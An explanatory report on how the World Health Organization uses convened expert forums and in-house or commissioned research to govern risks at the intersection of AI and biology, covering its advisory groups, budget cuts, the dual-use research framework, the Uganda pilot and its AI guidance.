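# Convened expert forums and in-house research as tools for governing risks from AI and biology

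## What is a convened expert forum, and why does the World Health Organization rely on them?

A convened expert forum is a group of outside experts whom an institution or charity gathers to assess evidence, agree on advice or coordinate action. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, has used such groups since its founding in 1948. They have advised it on vaccines, essential medicines and taxes on sugary drinks, and more recently on artificial intelligence (AI) and biological research that could cause harm. An institution can also run an in-house research programme to understand a danger. Such a programme produces new data through research that the institution's own staff plan and carry out, or that the institution directly commissions.

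Members of an expert forum judge how far to trust existing evidence and look for a position they can all endorse, whereas researchers produce new evidence.

### One question, two tools

Suppose WHO wanted to know whether a chatbot helps a novice do dangerous laboratory work.

If the WHO convened a forum, its secretariat, the permanent staff, would select the members, prepare the agenda and papers, and decide what to do with the advice. The fifteen or so members might include virologists, laboratory safety officers, people who test AI models, and a lawyer. Each would fill in a declaration of interests, a form listing financial and other ties that could bias the advice. The staff would send round the published studies, and the group would argue about whether the tasks in them resembled real laboratory work and whether findings about last year's chatbots apply to this year's. The staff might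 also run an expert elicitation, a procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements, usually as scores or probabilities. Some months later, the forum would produce a text on how worried to be and which safeguards governments and companies should adopt, without any new observations of novices doing laboratory work.

A research programme would make that observation with an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much an AI system improves people's performance on a task. Researchers could recruit 200 people with no laboratory training and set them harmless tasks that need the same skills as dangerous ones. Half would have ordinary internet access, and the other half would also have a chatbot. If, to use invented numbers, 20 of the 100 people in the internet group and 30 of the 100 in the chatbot group finished the tasks, the uplift would be ten percentage points. With groups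 of that size, the 95% confidence interval would run from about minus 2 to plus 22 points, so the chatbot may have had no effect or may have doubled the success rate.

A larger trial would narrow the range, but it wouldn't show whether ten points is too many or what a country with no biosafety law ought to do about it. Kieny and Moorthy (2018) make this point about health policy in general in *Systematic Analysis of Evidence and Sound Expert Assessment*. They argue that research seldom removes every uncertainty and that values and priorities have a proper place in setting goals, so somebody still has to deliberate over the options. Expert forums and in-house research therefore do different jobs, although they compete for the same money and staff. Forums also need research to draw on, because without a good experiment a panel can do little more than pool its members' guesses.

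Dual-use research is done for good ends, but its results could also be used to cause harm. The standard example is an experiment that makes a flu virus spread more easily in order to learn which natural strains to watch. Biorisk is the risk of harm from biological agents through accident, inadvertence or deliberate misuse, including laboratory leaks and bioterrorism. The chatbot question is part of AIxBio, the overlap between AI and the life sciences. AIxBio covers both general chatbots used for biology and biological design tools, which are specialised models that propose new proteins, for instance. Much of AIxBio is too new to have a settled literature, which is one reason institutions use horizon scans, structured searches for developments that are not yet pressing but may become so.

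### Three tests of advice

Work on environmental policy supplies the usual yardstick for judging a forum. David Cash and colleagues compared scientific advisory systems in several settings and concluded that three attributes decide whether advice has any effect. Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen (2018), in *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, took over the scheme for a study of WHO that rests on interviews with 35 of its senior staff. In their wording the attributes are:

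- **Quality**: the scientific adequacy of the evidence and arguments.
- **Relevance**: how well the advice answers the concerns and needs of the people who must decide.
- **Legitimacy**: whether the process was unbiased, respected the differing values of those with a stake, and treated opposing views fairly.

Gopinathan and colleagues write "quality" where Cash and colleagues wrote "credibility". The change matters a little because credibility depends on what the recipients think of the advice, while quality implies standards that hold regardless of their opinion, such as the use of evidence and peer review.

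The imaginary chatbot panel could fail any one of the tests while passing the others. If its members misread the trials, the advice lacks quality. If they write only about when companies should release a model, the advice is of little use to a health ministry in a country with no AI developers. And if most members come from a few rich countries and some work for those companies, governments elsewhere may ignore the advice even if it is scientifically sound and useful.

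Fixing one failing can also make another worse. For example, giving government officials seats on the panel would probably make its advice more relevant but the panel less independent. The framework also assumes that advice scoring higher on the three tests will do more to change what decision-makers do. This is plausible, but the framework does not prove it.

### The kinds of advisory body at WHO

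WHO has no single model for a forum. The inventory that Gopinathan and colleagues drew up in 2018 comes to six main kinds.

| Body | Formal rules | Whom it advises | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert committee | Regulations in WHO's Basic Documents, its collected governing texts | The Director-General, WHO and member states | Selection and use of essential medicines |
| Guideline development panel | A WHO handbook on method | Policymakers, health managers and clinicians | Antenatal care |
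| Technical advisory group | No general definition; practice varies | Usually a WHO department | Tuberculosis; immunization |
| Ad hoc technical meeting | None of its own | WHO, though the reports often carry policy recommendations | Taxes and diet (report published in 2016) |
| High-level commission | None of its own | WHO and member states | Social determinants of health |
| Group requested by member states | The resolution that requests it | The World Health Assembly, where member states meet | Reviews of the International Health Regulations |

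The Basic Documents fully define only expert committees and the standing panels of advisers behind them. WHO calls guideline panels, strategic advisory groups and commissions "non-expert advisory groups", even though their members are experts, because the distinction is a legal one. Under the Basic Documents, these bodies need only conform in general to the principles behind the regulations, above all by having a proper international and technical spread of expertise.

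Under the formal route, only national governments can appoint people to the panels from which expert committees are drawn, according to Kieny and Moorthy. The secretariat then chooses each committee's members from those panels. The committees meet mostly in closed session, and WHO publishes their proceedings. Their recommendations are not binding, but they have a fair amount of influence because a Director-General who decides against one must justify that to the Executive Board, the smaller body of member states that oversees WHO between Assemblies.

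A technical advisory group is a committee of experts who serve in a personal capacity for a fixed term. Like an expert committee, it cannot bind states. Most of these groups are standing bodies that advise a WHO department on priorities and strategy, while some write detailed guidance. The secretariat can often choose the members itself. The best-known group, the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization (SAGE), is stricter than WHO requires. It has issued an open call for nominations, and a panel of WHO staff and partner organisations has selected members from the nominees. Invited outsiders can attend its sessions and give their views, but only members draft the recommendations. SAGE has also written its own guidance on how to get from evidence to a recommendation. The category is loose enough to include both very careful and very casual groups, so the title "technical advisory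 group" is no guide to how carefully a group works.

Guideline panels have the most elaborate division of labour. WHO sets up four bodies for each guideline: a steering group, the panel itself, an external review group and a systematic review team, which searches for and appraises all the relevant studies by a stated method. This arrangement is fairly recent. In 2005 WHO asked its Advisory Committee on Health Research how to make better use of research in its recommendations. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (Oxman, Fretheim and Schünemann, 2006) introduced the background reviews for that advice. It described a worldwide move away from methods that rely heavily on expert opinion, after researchers had found expert recommendations at odds with the available evidence. A guideline panel now mostly interprets what a review team has collected. That works well for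 antenatal care, which has a long record of clinical trials, but it helps less with a technology on which there may be only a handful of studies.

WHO does not intend the reports of ad hoc meetings as formal recommendations, but it has occasionally promoted them as if they were. The widely publicised call for a tax on sugar-sweetened drinks appeared in the report of a technical meeting on fiscal policy and diet, which WHO published in 2016. Few people who heard the call can have known its source. Knowing which sort of body wrote a piece of "WHO advice" on AI or biology helps readers decide how much weight to give it.

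### Why WHO convenes

Gopinathan and colleagues note that WHO's constitution requires it to give objective and reliable information and advice on health, and that it has done so largely through committees. They also consider the ability to organise independent, evidence-based assessments central to WHO's authority.

Authority of that kind matters because WHO has little of any other. It cannot inspect a laboratory against a government's wishes, and it does not license AI models. It can adopt binding regulations on a few subjects, mainly the International Health Regulations on cross-border outbreaks, but member states negotiate the text and each may reject it. Nearly everything else it issues is voluntary advice. Even if WHO's own scientists in Geneva ran an excellent trial, ministries might not act on the results. A ministry has more reason to act on a recommendation if it trusts the people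 who debated it and if its own concerns came up in the debate.

Scholars of scientific advice make a version of this point when they contrast a "linear" model, in which good studies lead to good policy on their own, with a collaborative one, in which scientists and decision-makers work out together what information they need and what evidence will count. Most of them think the linear model is wrong. If they are right, a forum is partly a way to win consent, and some of its value depends on who takes part. But a group chosen to win governments' support may settle for whatever they will all accept.

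WHO also relies on convening because it has little research capacity of its own, partly by choice. Its constitution provides for research. But in 1949 the second World Health Assembly affirmed that WHO should advance research by coordinating and supporting existing expertise rather than creating its own institutes, according to *First-ever WHO Forum unites 800+ Collaborating Centres for stronger scientific collaboration* (2026), from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas. That decision still makes sense, because a new international laboratory would have duplicated work that universities were already doing, at member states' expense.

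The policy has exceptions. WHO's cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), employs its own scientists. WHO also hosts two special programmes, for research and training in tropical diseases and for research in human reproduction, which it co-sponsors with other international bodies. Scientists in universities, hospitals and national institutes carry out most of the studies that these programmes fund and coordinate. Directly commissioned research counts as an in-house programme, so WHO is not purely a convener. Still, a trial of chatbots and laboratory skills would not fit easily within either programme's remit.

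### Money and staff after the cuts

Even if member states changed their minds about the 1949 decision, this would be a hard time to build laboratories. In May 2025 they approved a base budget of US$4.2 billion for 2026–27, 22% less than the US$5.3 billion WHO had first planned (WHO, 2025). The drop from the 2024–25 budget of US$4.97 billion is 14% before inflation, according to Devex's *What you need to know about WHO’s 2026-2027 budget proposal*.

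An approved budget also doesn't guarantee that WHO will have the money to spend. By February 2026 it had raised about 85% of its core budget, and its Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told the Executive Board that the rest would be hard to raise (UN News, 2026). He listed emergency preparedness, the area on his list closest to biorisk, among the underfunded "pockets of poverty".

Much of the shortfall comes from the withdrawal of the United States, which used to provide around 18% of WHO's funding. The US government announced on 22 January 2026 that its withdrawal was complete. By then it had stopped its payments and recalled all its personnel, according to *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), from the CDC, the US public health agency. WHO calls this the "stated" withdrawal date and lists the matter as pending before its governing bodies. This caution has a legal basis,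 because the WHO constitution has no clause on leaving. When seven Soviet-bloc states tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, WHO refused to accept their exit and carried them as inactive members until they came back, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. Whatever the Assembly decides, WHO has lost the US money, but American academics can in principle still sit on its panels because advisory group members serve in a personal capacity.

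WHO had 9,401 staff in January 2025 and expected to lose 2,371 posts, about a quarter, by June 2026, according to a WHO presentation described in The New Arab's *WHO to shed over 2,000 jobs by mid-2026, document shows*. That would leave about 7,030 staff. Think Global Health reported that the Director-General's staffing report to the Assembly put the workforce at 8,569 in 2025, so most of the reduction came after that count. These figures exclude consultants, and WHO engaged more than 8,000 of them in 2024, according to Health Policy Watch. The number of people doing WHO's work may therefore have fallen by more or less than a quarter.

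In May 2026 Tedros told the Board that the restructuring was complete and the organisation more stable, but that "significant risks remain" (WHO, 2026). He asked governments for three further rises in membership dues, which WHO can spend as it chooses, whereas donors earmark much of what they give. Dues covered only 16% of the budget in 2020–21, and member states have agreed to raise them to half of the core budget by 2030–31. Until then, a research programme on AIxBio would need a donor willing to fund it.

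Convening seems a natural fallback for an agency in this position, since its advisers usually work unpaid. WHO appears to agree. Its *Executive Overview* of recent results lists both protecting core functions and using its convening power as aims of the realignment. Some outside critics want WHO to go further. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, counts leadership and convening among WHO's comparative advantages, alongside health security and global public goods, but finds that the money has not followed the stated priorities.

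But a forum needs people to find the members, check them for conflicts of interest, commission the reviews and get the final text finished. Health Policy Watch found that junior and mid-level professionals, who probably do much of this work, were among the groups that lost the most posts.

### The collaborating centres

Because WHO lacks laboratories, it also uses those of other institutions, known as collaborating centres. WHO's *Collaborating centres* defines a collaborating centre as an institution, such as a research institute or part of a university, that the Director-General designates to carry out activities in support of WHO's programmes. The centre keeps its own budget and staff, who stay with their existing employer. WHO gets expertise and sometimes data, and the centre gets the title and a closer connection to WHO.

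WHO has more than 800 collaborating centres in over 80 countries, but for some 77 years it never brought the whole network together. The first such meeting was a hybrid event in Lyon on 7–9 April 2026, held alongside the French government's One Health Summit under the theme "Collaborating for a Healthier Future" (WHO, 2026). WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus called the centres "immensely valuable but under-utilized".

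In his closing remarks (WHO, 2026), Tedros acknowledged that most centres are in high-income countries, while the countries with most of the world's people and the heaviest burden of disease have too few. On the chatbot question, this imbalance would be a problem first for legitimacy and then for quality, because the centres best equipped to study that question are likely to be in the countries that also build the chatbots. The centres wanted less paperwork, a relationship that did not revolve around annual reports, and a say in setting WHO's priorities. Tedros told them that WHO would rely on them "more than ever before", and promised a joint committee of centres and secretariat, two online meetings for the whole network and a second gathering in Geneva in April 2027.

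WHO is building a more research-focused arrangement alongside this one. Its Collaborative Open Research Consortia link leading institutes, and through them thousands of scientists, to speed up work on vaccines, diagnostics and treatments for "Disease X", a placeholder name for an unknown pathogen that could cause the next pandemic. PAHO presents them as part of the same effort to widen the network. The consortia are meant to produce new evidence, with WHO coordinating and other institutions running the laboratories, much as the Assembly of 1949 intended.

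If WHO wanted the chatbot trial, one of its more realistic options would be to ask a collaborating centre to run it. The centre would have to be interested, and it would probably have to find the money too, because centres support WHO in kind. To help centres with funding, Tedros offered in Lyon to write letters of support for their grant applications.

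## How do WHO's advisory groups on biology and on AI work, and what have they produced?

WHO already has a technical advisory group working on a subject close to the chatbot question. This group, which WHO abbreviates to TAG-RULS DUR (the "dual-use group" for short), advises on dual-use research and on using the life sciences responsibly. It first met in January 2024. WHO's advice on AI comes from other groups, which mostly deal with AI as a tool for hospitals, clinics and health ministries. Both the dual-use group and the AI groups have published a fair amount, but little of it concerns AI and dangerous biology together.

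### The 2022 framework

The dual-use group supports the *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*, which WHO issued in September 2022. WHO believes no single arrangement would suit every country, so it offers the voluntary framework as a starting point from which countries can write their own rules.

Outside experts helped to prepare the framework. WHO formed four working groups to do this, according to *Towards a global guidance framework for the responsible use of life sciences* by the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies. In September 2021, when only three of the groups existed, 47 experts met to discuss their drafts. They told WHO (2021) that most people in the life sciences did not see dual use as an immediate priority and that the field had no shared vocabulary for it. The participants adopted a set of guiding values and broadly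 agreed on the tools. They left a glossary for later, as well as some case studies and imagined scenarios that experts would use to judge the framework.

The finished framework divides biorisk management into biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and the oversight of dual-use research. In a university laboratory studying a bat virus, biosafety covers the practices that stop the virus from infecting staff or escaping, such as using sealed cabinets and filtering the air. Laboratory biosecurity covers the measures that stop people from stealing or misusing the samples, such as locked freezers and stock records. Oversight of dual-use research means asking, before the experiment starts and again before publication, whether the results could help someone do harm, which even a laboratory with excellent biosafety and biosecurity may never have considered.

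WHO provides nine values and principles, six steps for putting the framework into practice, and checklists for governments, research institutions, publishers and others.

Whether WHO's framework applies to AI depends on its definitions. WHO defines dual-use research to include methods, products and technologies as well as knowledge. A biological design tool that a university trains on viral proteins fits that definition. A general chatbot fits less well, because a software company built it for other purposes and its developers may never have thought of themselves as doing biology. According to the glossary in WHO's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* (2024), a report on a trial in Uganda, the framework uses the term for work in the life sciences, but its principles also apply to other scientific fields. The InterAcademy Partnership also lists risks from "converging technologies" among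 those the framework should help countries to recognise and reduce. WHO could therefore apply the framework to chatbots without rewriting it, but someone would have to work out what the principles require of an AI company.

### Choosing the members

WHO published an open call for experts to join the dual-use group, with a deadline of 1 September 2023. The InterAcademy Partnership (2023) posted the call and asked readers to share it.

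WHO appointed 20 people to its life sciences advisory group for two years, taking into account technical expertise, geography and gender balance, according to WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences*. It sought expertise in fields ranging from virology and synthetic biology to ethics, international law, foresight and disinformation. It also listed AI, along with chemistry and nanotechnology, as one of the "associated disciplines".

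Members work in a wide range of countries, including Nigeria, Egypt, Algeria, Uganda, Pakistan, Indonesia, Japan, China and the United States. The group has ample expertise in laboratory safety, with members including the head of the Dutch biosecurity office, the director of a Japanese biosafety research centre and the chair of the biorisk committee at an Indonesian primate centre. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Leifan Wang, a lawyer at Tianjin University, are also members.

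The imaginary panel on chatbots needed people who test AI models for a living, and the dual-use group does not appear to have any. WHO lists the jobs of 19 members, and none is in AI. Neither is the job of another member, Filippa Lentzos, who teaches science and international security at King's College London. Job titles are a crude measure of what members know, though. Anita Cicero is deputy director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on AI and biological risk, and an epidemiologist may know a good deal about machine learning.

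Each member completed a declaration of interests before appointment, and the secretariat judged whether the person's participation would create a conflict. Members must report any change in their interests. WHO can also ask for a new declaration before a meeting and use it to decide whether the member may take part.

Members must not take instructions from any government, which matters because several of them are public employees. David Ulaeto works at the British government's defence laboratory, Bratati Kar manages a biotechnology section in the Canadian government, and Maxwell Otim Onapa is a commissioner in the Ugandan government. WHO would find it hard to avoid appointing such people, since states own many of the laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and regulate the rest. They serve in a personal capacity, but no form can show how closely their outlook follows their employer's.

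The terms of appointment also limit the group's independence from WHO, which may end a member's appointment at any time if WHO's interests require it. This clause may have good uses, such as removing a member who leaks confidential papers, but members who wanted to criticise the secretariat would do so knowing that WHO has this power.

### What the group may do

The group has four functions, all advisory. It makes recommendations to WHO on the science and strategy of reducing biorisks and governing dual-use research. It identifies gaps and suggests priorities to WHO as a whole and to the unit responsible for the subject. It comments on that unit's project on responsible use of the life sciences. If WHO asks, it also advises on a mechanism for reporting on biorisks and dual-use research.

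The last function could be the most important. No country has to tell WHO about a worrying experiment, and a reporting mechanism might at least give WHO some knowledge of such work. But the group takes up the subject only at WHO's request, and member states that dislike outside scrutiny would have a strong incentive to discourage that request.

None of the group's functions includes research. If the group wanted to know how often laboratories review their experiments for dual-use risks, it could recommend a survey, but the secretariat would have to find the staff and money.

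### Five meetings in a year

The group met five times between January 2024 and January 2025, and WHO has published a report on each meeting.

| Meeting | Report published |
|---|---|
| 24 January 2024 (inaugural) | 3 April 2024 |
| 16–18 April 2024, Geneva | 26 September 2024 |
| 25 June 2024 | 17 November 2024 |
| 30 October 2024 | 4 March 2025 |
| 22 January 2025 | 13 May 2025 |

The reports took between ten weeks and a little over five months to appear. The secretariat heard the advice at the meetings, so the delay need not have slowed WHO's own work, but it matters more for governments and laboratories. Five months matters little for a subject like biosafety cabinets, but in AI, companies can replace the models the experts discussed in that time.

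The June 2024 meeting was scheduled to last 90 minutes (WHO, 2024). The first 50 minutes were open to observers. The closed part included 35 minutes for updates from four working groups, or just under nine minutes each. The working groups covered advances in science and technology, putting biorisk management into practice, education and training, and support for oversight. AI fits best with the first of these. This schedule only makes sense if the working groups do most of their work between meetings and the full group coordinates them.

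The April meeting was longer and was the first that members held in person. Two members described it in *Building Trust Through Transparency in Biorisk Management* (Madad and Lentzos, 2024), writing for themselves and not for the group. They focused on openness, and wanted scientists to communicate the purpose, benefits and possible harms of risky research and the public to help make policy. They thought this would help rebuild the trust in science that the COVID-19 pandemic had damaged. A full account of a dangerous experiment could itself be dangerous, a problem they partly address by asking that research be conducted "as openly as possible". A laboratory can, for example, tell its neighbours that it is making a virus more transmissible without publishing the method.

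The group also follows the work of related advisory groups within WHO, which announced one hybrid meeting in Geneva partly so that members could discuss those groups' activities.

The group's status in 2026 is unclear. Its two-year term, if counted from the inaugural meeting, ended in January 2026. WHO thanked the group for its advice in a document dated 5 February 2026, but that could refer to work from the year before. In May 2026 the group's official page still gave the two-year term and had no notice of a renewal, and the latest meeting report on the page was from January 2025. WHO may well have extended the appointments without announcing it. A notice on the page would help governments know whose advice they are reading.

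### The Uganda pilot

WHO's most substantial attempt to apply the framework took place in Uganda. The pilot grew out of a regional workshop in Nairobi in January 2023, a year before the dual-use group first met, so it cannot have resulted from the group's advice. The group heard about it when Ugandan representatives presented their experience at the April 2024 meeting. Onapa, a member of the group, also co-wrote the Ugandan report.

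Uganda had practical reasons to volunteer. It has regular outbreaks of dangerous diseases such as Ebola, and its laboratories store pathogens for diagnosis and research. A 2023 external evaluation had found that the country lacked a comprehensive legal framework for biosafety and biosecurity. The Office of the Prime Minister coordinated the pilot, WHO supported it, and the Canadian foreign ministry funded it.

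The work began in October 2023 with a survey of 36 organisations, including government agencies, universities, hospitals, drug companies and charities. About 80% did not know the framework at all, and two reported earlier training on it. More than half of the respondents had a low understanding of dual-use research, although two thirds of the organisations had more than ten years of research experience. Respondents knew much more about ordinary biosafety, and most organisations had a biosafety officer and access controls.

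Although the concept was new to most respondents, 83% believed that their organisation was working on projects that counted as dual-use research. This probably reflects how wide the definition is, since somebody could misuse the results of almost any study of a pathogen, but it could also mean that Ugandan laboratories do a lot of risky work. The framework has a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern", for work that a person could easily use to cause harm with little or no modification. A survey that separated the two categories would have been much more helpful to the government in deciding where to send its few inspectors.

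The organisers chose the 36 organisations deliberately, so the percentages describe only those organisations, not Ugandan science as a whole. Still, the survey provided data that a panel in Geneva could not have. The experts of 2021 had a general impression that dual use was a low priority for scientists, and the survey measured a version of this in one country.

Three workshops followed, with about 80, 30 and 50 participants, making the pilot a convened expert forum again. The participants drew up a road map, pressed for a biosafety and biosecurity bill, and assigned roles to some two dozen national bodies. These included some less obvious choices, such as the tax authority, which would watch imports of equipment, and the Civil Aviation Authority, which would monitor the movement of materials that terrorists might use. The list contains no ministry or agency for information technology, so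 the road map would not tell a Ugandan official whom to contact with concerns about chatbots and biology.

At the last workshop, on 15 March 2024, participants asked who would lead the work and how Uganda would benefit from it. The science minister, Monica Musenero, decided on the spot that her own secretariat would lead and that the chief scientist of the national science council would start at once. The survey had shown that few people knew the framework, but it took a meeting to give someone the job of changing that.

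WHO and Uganda had described the pilot as a test of whether the framework was feasible, relevant and applicable, because nobody had yet validated its tools in many countries. The pilot produced little evidence on these questions. Most of the work was telling people about the framework. The organisers had no comparison group and did not report a second survey to see whether the workshops had improved anyone's understanding. They showed that a government could take up the framework and plan around it, but finding out whether laboratories that use it are any safer would require several years of data on what those laboratories do.

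### A course, a set of answers and a meeting with publishers

WHO has also turned the framework into an online course on its training platform, the WHO Academy. The course explains how someone could misuse biological research and emerging technologies, and how to identify and reduce the risk. It is available in several languages, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *New WHO Online Course on Dual-Use Research*. The course addresses the gap that the Ugandan survey found. Completion figures would give some indication of its reach, and testing learners some months later would be more informative.

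The clearest evidence of the dual-use group's own work is WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), a seven-page supplement to the framework. In it, WHO thanks the group for its advice and particularly credits its working group on education and training. The supplement is for people the framework covered only briefly, such as journal editors, private companies, young people and scientists in biodefence (military and civilian research that prepares for biological attack). The framework does not explicitly mention biodefence, but WHO now explains that the framework's checklists apply there too. This clarification is useful because biodefence laboratories handle some of the most dangerous agents and have the strongest reasons for secrecy.

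Other answers are more general, such as that life sciences companies should adopt sound safety measures, fund ethical research and work closely with regulators. Few companies would object to this advice or have to change anything because of it. The supplement does not mention AI, although it appeared in February 2026 and opens by remarking that science often moves faster than regulation. WHO also listed a tool for evaluating how well countries manage biorisk, but described it as "forthcoming". Without such a tool, it is hard for WHO to know whether the framework is working.

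Journals have no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of publishing dual-use research. Many screen papers voluntarily, but inconsistently. On 30 September 2025, WHO held a separate meeting with representatives of major journal publishers, editors and one publisher of preprints (papers that scientists post online before peer review). They compared their methods, according to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*. Some journals ask authors to declare possible misuse, some send worrying papers to specialist reviewers, and some have a procedure for referring hard cases to senior editors.

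The participants also discussed the system's weaknesses. An author rejected by one journal can publish elsewhere, so a careful journal may only change where a dangerous paper appears. Definitions of dual-use research differ, and AI makes the risks harder to assess. The participants concluded that journals need more consistent methods, more expertise in new fields and better management of sensitive data and code.

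Of the outputs connected with the framework, that last conclusion is probably the closest to AIxBio policy. When researchers publish a biological design tool, the paper may be harmless, but a malicious user would want the code and the trained model. A rule about sensitive code would therefore cover some AI systems that a review of the text alone would miss, though not models that companies release without submitting a paper.

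The publishers' meeting is also a good use of WHO's convening power. A few organisations control much of scientific publishing, none of them wants to be the only strict one, and WHO has no commercial stake. The meeting produced no binding agreement, but publishers need to learn what the others do before they can agree on a common standard.

### WHO's guidance on AI

WHO began its work on AI with ethics. It appointed experts in ethics, law, human rights and digital technology, and their work led to guidance on AI for health in June 2021. The guidance has six principles: protect people's autonomy, promote well-being and safety, make systems transparent and explainable, hold someone accountable, include everyone fairly, and build AI that is responsive and sustainable. The 2022 framework has a similar structure, starting with agreed values and basing practical advice on them.

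In January 2024 WHO added guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in and produce several kinds of data, such as text and images. The guidance contains more than 40 recommendations for governments, technology companies and health-care providers. One is that independent third parties should audit widely used models after their release. WHO was concerned with effects on patients, privacy and human rights. But the auditors would already have access to the model, so the audits would also be a sensible place to test whether it gives dangerous biological advice.

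WHO runs the Global Initiative on AI for Health jointly with the UN agencies for telecommunications and intellectual property. The initiative held its second meeting in Singapore in March 2025.

WHO's regional office for Europe set up its own technical advisory group on AI in September 2025. The group will help develop training, research and policy recommendations, and advise on how to introduce and monitor AI in health care so that it is safe, effective and fair. WHO expects it to meet at least once a year, with extra sessions as needed. One meeting a year is very little for AI, so what the group achieves will depend mostly on the extra sessions and on how much its members do in between.

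The same office has also tried a much more open format, a five-week online dialogue on responsible AI in health held between October and December 2025. Researchers, policymakers and digital health specialists from 105 countries took part, according to *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance*, from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe. The European region has 53 member states, so about half or more of the countries must have been outside it. The main message was that health systems should measure their progress by how ready they are to govern AI, not how fast they introduce it.

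An exercise like this has legitimacy because almost anyone with an interest could take part. Its weakness is that its conclusions tend to be general. People from 105 countries can agree that governance matters, but they are much less likely to agree on which test, and what score on it, should stop a hospital from using a model.

In September 2026 WHO also produced a report on the ethics review of AI-related research. Ethics committees mainly protect the people who take part in a study, while dual-use oversight is meant to protect people whom others might harm with the results. But Uganda's road map gives the national science council the task of bringing dual-use questions into the work of research ethics committees. If committees elsewhere also considered these questions, one review could cover both the risks to volunteers in an AI study and the possible misuse of the finished model.

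### The Science Council

WHO's Science Council has a remit wide enough for both AI and biology. The Director-General founded it in April 2021 to advise him directly on urgent scientific issues and on new technologies that could affect health. WHO's *Science Council* lists five functions: assessing urgent issues, looking for new ones (including threats to global health), giving direction to WHO's research strategy, reviewing WHO's guidance rapidly and in confidence when the Director-General asks, and taking on other duties at his request.

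Harold Varmus, a cancer researcher and Nobel laureate, chaired the original ten-member council. Most of the others were leading figures in genetics, infectious disease or epidemiology. The council produced two main reports, one on widening access to genomics and one on using digital technologies responsibly in global health and reducing inequalities. WHO opened a draft of the digital report for comment in January 2025, and HealthAI, a non-profit that promotes responsible AI in health, was among those that responded. Public comment is an inexpensive way to catch mistakes and omissions, and more of WHO's groups could use it.

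WHO then enlarged the council. It called for 15 to 20 experts to serve unpaid and meet at least three times a year. In August 2026 it appointed 21, from every WHO region, according to Channel Africa's *WHO renews Science Council to guide health policy on emerging technologies*. Two are youth members, selected through WHO's Youth Council. The new members' fields include engineering and emerging technologies as well as public health and biomedicine. Announcing the appointments, Tedros named AI, biotechnology, gene editing and synthetic biology among the advances moving at "an extraordinary rate".

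The members will serve for two years, according to the Elsevier Foundation's *Congratulations to Dr. Iris Blom on her appointment* (2026), a notice about one of them from a scientific publisher's charity. That guarantees about six meetings. The earlier council took more than five years to produce two reports, so at the same pace the new one would finish about one in its term. To produce a full report on AIxBio, it would probably have to choose the subject early and give up other work. It could give advice faster through the confidential reviews, but governments would not see it.

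### Who would handle the chatbot question?

WHO has two further advisory groups on biology. WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on Biosafety (TAG-B)* describes a committee on laboratory safety and security whose expertise includes "evolving technology". The Health-Security Interface Technical Advisory Group deals with matters that concern both health and security agencies, including the public health response to the deliberate use of a biological or chemical agent. WHO sought new members for this group in its *Call for Experts* (2025).

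Each of these bodies could take up part of the chatbot question.

| WHO body | Main subject | The part it could take |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use group | Oversight of research in the life sciences | How laboratories and journals should treat biological AI tools |
| Biosafety group | Safety and security of laboratories | Whether to tighten control of the materials a novice would need |
| Health-security group | Health aspects of security, including deliberate attacks | How health authorities should prepare for more capable attackers |
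| European AI group | AI in health care | Whether checks on medical chatbots should include tests for misuse |
| Science Council | Urgent scientific issues of any kind | Whether WHO should make the subject a priority, and who should lead |

No WHO group's published remit gives it clear responsibility for AIxBio. To judge how much a chatbot helps someone misuse biology, a group would have to read uplift studies critically, know how companies test their models, and understand what makes laboratory work hard for a beginner. The dual-use group has many members who understand the laboratory work. The AI groups should find the studies and model testing easier, but their tasks concern AI as a medical tool, and an expert in whether a model reads X-rays fairly may never have thought about pathogens.

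The gap is narrower among the staff. In 2024 Anna Laura Ross headed the unit responsible for the dual-use group, and WHO also names her as head of the Science Council's secretariat. WHO's *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research* presents the wider project on responsible life sciences alongside WHO's foresight work, which includes its horizon scans. So a concern raised by the dual-use group could easily reach the Director-General's scientific advisers. But this arrangement is fragile because it depends on a few officials, particularly as WHO has just lost about a quarter of its posts.

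WHO could close much of the gap without creating another committee. When it renews the dual-use group, it could appoint two or three people who evaluate AI models, since the group's terms of reference already allow for AI expertise. It could also hold a joint session. WHO reported that its health-security group held a similar meeting in July 2024 with representatives of INTERPOL, the UN's disarmament office and WHO's other relevant advisory groups. Outside WHO, the AIxBio Global Forum already tries to bring biology and AI experts together.

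AI companies would be harder to bring in. The dual-use group advises WHO, WHO advises governments, and few governments have a leading AI developer within their borders. WHO could instead approach the companies directly, as it did when it met with publishers, who also decide what to release, and asked them to compare their methods. The developers of the most capable models are also few, and each worries that caution will lose it business. They would have less reason to attend than the publishers did, since WHO's work is closer to a medical journal's than to a software company's. But a one-day meeting costs little, and WHO would at least learn which companies test their models for biological misuse and what they do with the results.

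## How do expert groups decide which risks come first?

A panel can take up only a few subjects a year, so someone at WHO has to choose them before any expert gives advice. The chatbot question would reach an advisory group only if it looked more pressing than, say, antibiotic resistance or vaccine supply. WHO uses horizon scans, among other tools, to make these choices. It set up a foresight function in its Science Division in 2020 to help member states plan for new technologies, and published three large scans between 2021 and 2023.

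### Three scans

In the 2021 scan of dual-use research, a group of experts looked for developments that could cause concern over the next two decades and chose 15 priorities, according to a summary by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. Luke Kemp, a researcher at the centre, prepared the report.

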